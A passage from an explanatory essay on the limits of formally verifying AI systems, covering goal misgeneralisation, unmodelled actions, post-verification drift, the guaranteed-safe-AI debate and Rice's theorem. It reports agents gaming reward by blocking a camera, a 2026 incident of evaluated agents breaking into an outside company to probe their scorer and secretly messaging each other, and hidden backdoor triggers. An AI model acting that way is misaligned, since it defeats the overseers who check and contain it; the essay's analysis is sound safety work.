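4. Training produces a policy that pursues what the reward measures.
5. The environment model contains every relevant action.
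6. The deployed agent is the one that the designer verified.

The first premise fails when a sorting contract permits an empty list, the second fails when a camera misses a decoration, and the third fails when discounting gives a risky route a higher return than a safe one.

The fourth premise matters most when the designer has verified only the reward. If a model checker examines the trained policy instead, the result does not depend on what goal the policy has learned. But the result covers only the situations in the model, so the model still has to be complete, and the agent has to stay the same after the check.

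### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Suppose the office robot trains in 100 simulated buildings, and in 99 of them the coffee machine is at the end of the longest corridor. The reward is correct in all 100. A robot that has learned to go to the end of the longest corridor finds coffee in 99% of the buildings. If training stops once the success rate is within two percentage points of the best possible, it may produce this robot. In new buildings, where only one coffee machine in ten is at the end of the longest corridor, the robot succeeds 10% of the time. In the other 90%, it still opens doors and avoids obstacles, but it goes to the wrong place.

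This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, where the goal people give the system is an imperfect proxy.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one video game, the agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. In another, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

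Sometimes the training reward does not determine which behaviour is right. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem about nine times out of ten, but the reward had never distinguished colour from shape.

This ambiguity remains even when every training label is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct. With such labels, predicting the correct label and predicting the label a human engineer would give are both optimal. The two predictions differ on code written to deceive the engineer.

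Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that ordinary training permits such failures. Let α be the share of training situations in which pursuing the proxy goal can reduce true reward, and scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in these situations and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training that accepts any policy within ε of the optimum may therefore accept this one when α ≤ ε.

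Their remedy is to train on the situations where the agent has the most regret, which is the difference between the best achievable return and the agent's own. The corridor robot has a regret of 1 in the hundredth building, so an adversary that selects for high regret will keep choosing that building. If the robot can observe which building it is in, some policy has zero regret in every building. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero therefore loses at most ε in any mixture of the buildings.

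In their experiments with three grid games, ordinary training led to the wrong goal unless the revealing situations made up about 10% of training in two games and 1% in the third. (In the coin game of Langosco and colleagues, 2% was enough for a large improvement.) The regret-based methods usually worked even when these situations were rarer, but in the game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it could not estimate the best achievable return accurately.

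The remedy also works only if the simulator can produce the revealing situations and the reward is correct in them. If no simulated building has its coffee machine elsewhere, the adversary cannot select one that would reveal the unexpected behaviour.

Goal misgeneralisation is hard to state as a property that a verifier could check. Langosco and colleagues define it as behaviour that earns low reward and is better explained by the pursuit of some goal than by an arbitrary policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that such definitions leave open what counts as low reward.

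### Actions that the model leaves out

A model checker explores only the actions in its model. A model of the office robot might contain the cells, the decorations and four movements, but not the camera. The real robot may be able to raise its tray in front of the lens, after which it receives no "decoration" labels. A proof about the four movements does not cover this action. Training may favour it, because the labels determine the reward.

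The mechanism that computes the reward is part of the environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into an outside company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. METR cautions that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI had also intended to keep its agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. A proof that assumed the agents were isolated and could not reach outside systems could have been valid without covering any of this behaviour.

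### Changes after verification

A proof about a neural policy applies to one set of weights, and further training changes those weights. In Gross's taxi task, a revision of the weights lowered the probability of meeting the fuel requirement from 1 to 0. REVEL avoids this problem because its proof covers only the symbolic shield, but REVEL has to prove each updated shield safe as well.

Continued learning can also change the behaviour a reward produces. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an agent that earned its reward by chopping trees. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down the entire forest and went without reward for a long time before finding a sustainable strategy. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that little is known about how successive training stages shape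 behaviour in new situations. It studies agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

A new tool adds an action that the old proof did not cover, and it can give old actions new consequences. Suppose a shield keeps the office robot out of the mail room. If the robot later gains the ability to send messages, it can ask a second robot to go there, even though the shield still works as its designers proved.

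An agent's surroundings may change even if the agent does not. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of people who drive more aggressively around self-driving cars after getting used to them, which could invalidate earlier safety tests. They argue that designers should assume such shifts will happen, partly because powerful AI systems will create new situations.

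One proposed protection is a run-time monitor that checks whether the model's assumptions still hold and switches to a backup system if they don't. The backup has a less demanding specification, such as stopping safely, and relies on weaker assumptions. However, the monitor can check only assumptions that someone has written down, and it must detect a violation early enough for the backup to work.

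Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, raises the more basic problem that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine is the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden backdoor. The user of a chatbot on a remote server cannot inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections. As a partial answer, Dalrymple and colleagues describe building systems from simple hardware components that have their own proofs and reveal any tampering.

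### The case for guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not

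The AI system itself can remain a black box, and the approach also allows verification that falls short of a complete proof. On its 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, a standard set of tests is at level 2 and a sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9.

They argue mainly that tests cannot provide enough confidence in systems that might cause great harm. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also hide a trigger in a model that testers would have almost no chance of finding. They cite bridges as a precedent for improving safety through better theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but now fewer than 0.4% fail per decade.

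The bridge example supports using models more than it supports using proofs. Dickson points out that structural engineers use their models to estimate tolerances and do not claim to guarantee what a bridge will do.

The proposal is also much less precise for open settings than for closed ones. One of its examples is a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". The world model for this example covers different home layouts and constraints on the robot. A verifier would need a formal definition of harm and a model of everything in a home that could lead to it.

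### Whether the world can be modelled accurately enough

Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

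Living things are even harder to simulate. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need data about the body's initial state, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the biological models in some proposals are far beyond present science. He welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

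One reader replied that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make. Their near-term examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving this does not require a simulation of the human body. The narrower specification makes the proof feasible, but the proof does not cover pathogens outside the specified set.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection about complexity. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε on each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is only 37%. To guarantee 95%, ε would have to be about 1 in 20,000. That error bound would also have to hold on the steps the policy actually takes, because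 a model that is accurate on average can still be wrong in the states the policy leads to.

A safety proof has to cover every plan that an agent might try, whereas the agent needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, and it can correct mistakes along the way. So, contrary to their next argument, an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would not necessarily show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible.

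One argument for using a world model is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over a test whose assumptions nobody has stated. But real-world testing is still needed because it can expose a fault that no one thought to model.

One proposal for handling human behaviour is to list what people might do, without assigning probabilities, and prove safety for every possibility. This avoids predicting what individuals will do, but it can make a robot useless. Suppose people may move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, and a robot needs half a second to stop. To be certain of avoiding a collision while moving, the robot must stay more than a metre from everyone, so it can never pass a person in a corridor 1.5 metres wide.

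Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, defended the approach in the comments on Dickson's post. He argued that physicists already know the laws behind everyday phenomena and that engineers have formal models based on those laws. Another commenter objected that engineers' approximations are specific to each application and often rely on measurements rather than derivations from physics.

A proof can also miss unexpected behaviour in software, where exact models are possible in principle. A program's apparently harmless series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To rule this out, a proof about the program would need a model of every server the program might contact. Omohundro proposes verifying the infrastructure instead, so that no attacker in a specified class can break it. This is more practical for systems that one organisation controls, but it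 does not protect a server whose owner has not replaced the old software.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics claim that verification is impossible in principle. *The Verification Gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Rice's theorem. This 1953 result shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has a given behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do.

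No algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever sends a forbidden command, because such an algorithm could solve the halting problem. For any program P that does not contain the command, we can build a program Q that runs P and then sends the command. Q sends the command if and only if P finishes. An algorithm that could check every Q could therefore decide whether each P finishes, which no algorithm can do.

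A proof checker avoids this limit by rejecting any program without a valid proof, so it also rejects some safe programs. In response to the related argument from the halting problem, Omohundro argues that designers don't have to verify general software, because they can build systems to be verifiable. For the office robot, a computer can check all 432 product states. A fixed neural network with a bounded set of inputs does not pose the halting problem either, although checking it may take too long.

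The theorem matters more for agents that write and run their own programs. Designers can't know in advance what those programs will be, so the designers would have to require a proof for each one or restrict what the programs can do. A trained network is also difficult to design for verification, because nobody chooses its individual weights.

A newer impossibility result depends on similarly strong requirements. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that safety, trust and artificial general intelligence are incompatible under their definitions. A safe system never makes a false claim, and a generally intelligent one always matches or exceeds human capability. The result does not rule out a safe system that leaves some questions unanswered.

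### World models that change with the agent

Delgrange considers it inadequate to train a policy first and verify it afterwards if the environment and the agent's goals keep changing. He proposes that the agent should learn, verify and revise its world model throughout its use:

1. When the agent encounters something new, a language model proposes a specification or divides the task into parts.
2. The language model writes a program that describes how this part of the environment works.
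3. A model checker tests the program against the specification and reports any counterexamples.
4. The language model revises the program, and the agent uses it to plan or to learn a policy.
5. The agent acts, collects new observations and starts again.

In his warehouse example, a blocked corridor makes part of the original specification impossible to meet. The language model revises the specification and writes a new model, which the verifier checks before the agent looks for another route.

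Delgrange suggests building on safe policy improvement to decide whether to accept a new policy. The agent keeps a set of world models that are consistent with its data and changes its policy only if the new one is at least as good in all of them. Suppose the current policy has a 95% chance of a safe delivery in each of three models, and a new policy has chances of 97%, 98% and 90%. The agent keeps the current policy because the new one is worse in the third model. But if all three models omit the forklifts on a shortcut, the agent may accept a policy that takes the shortcut. Existing methods of this kind also need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments.

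Delgrange's research agenda reports no experiments. Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may contradict one another, that repeated verification may be too slow, and that gradual changes to the model or the specification can amplify errors. If the language model may rewrite the specification whenever the agent cannot meet it, someone also has to check that the new version still expresses what people want.

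He also suggests using the verifier's results as a reward for the language model. This could recreate the problem of trivial contracts, because a world model without forklifts makes it easier to prove that no collisions occur. The reward would also have to measure how well the world model predicts new observations, including those from places the agent rarely visits.
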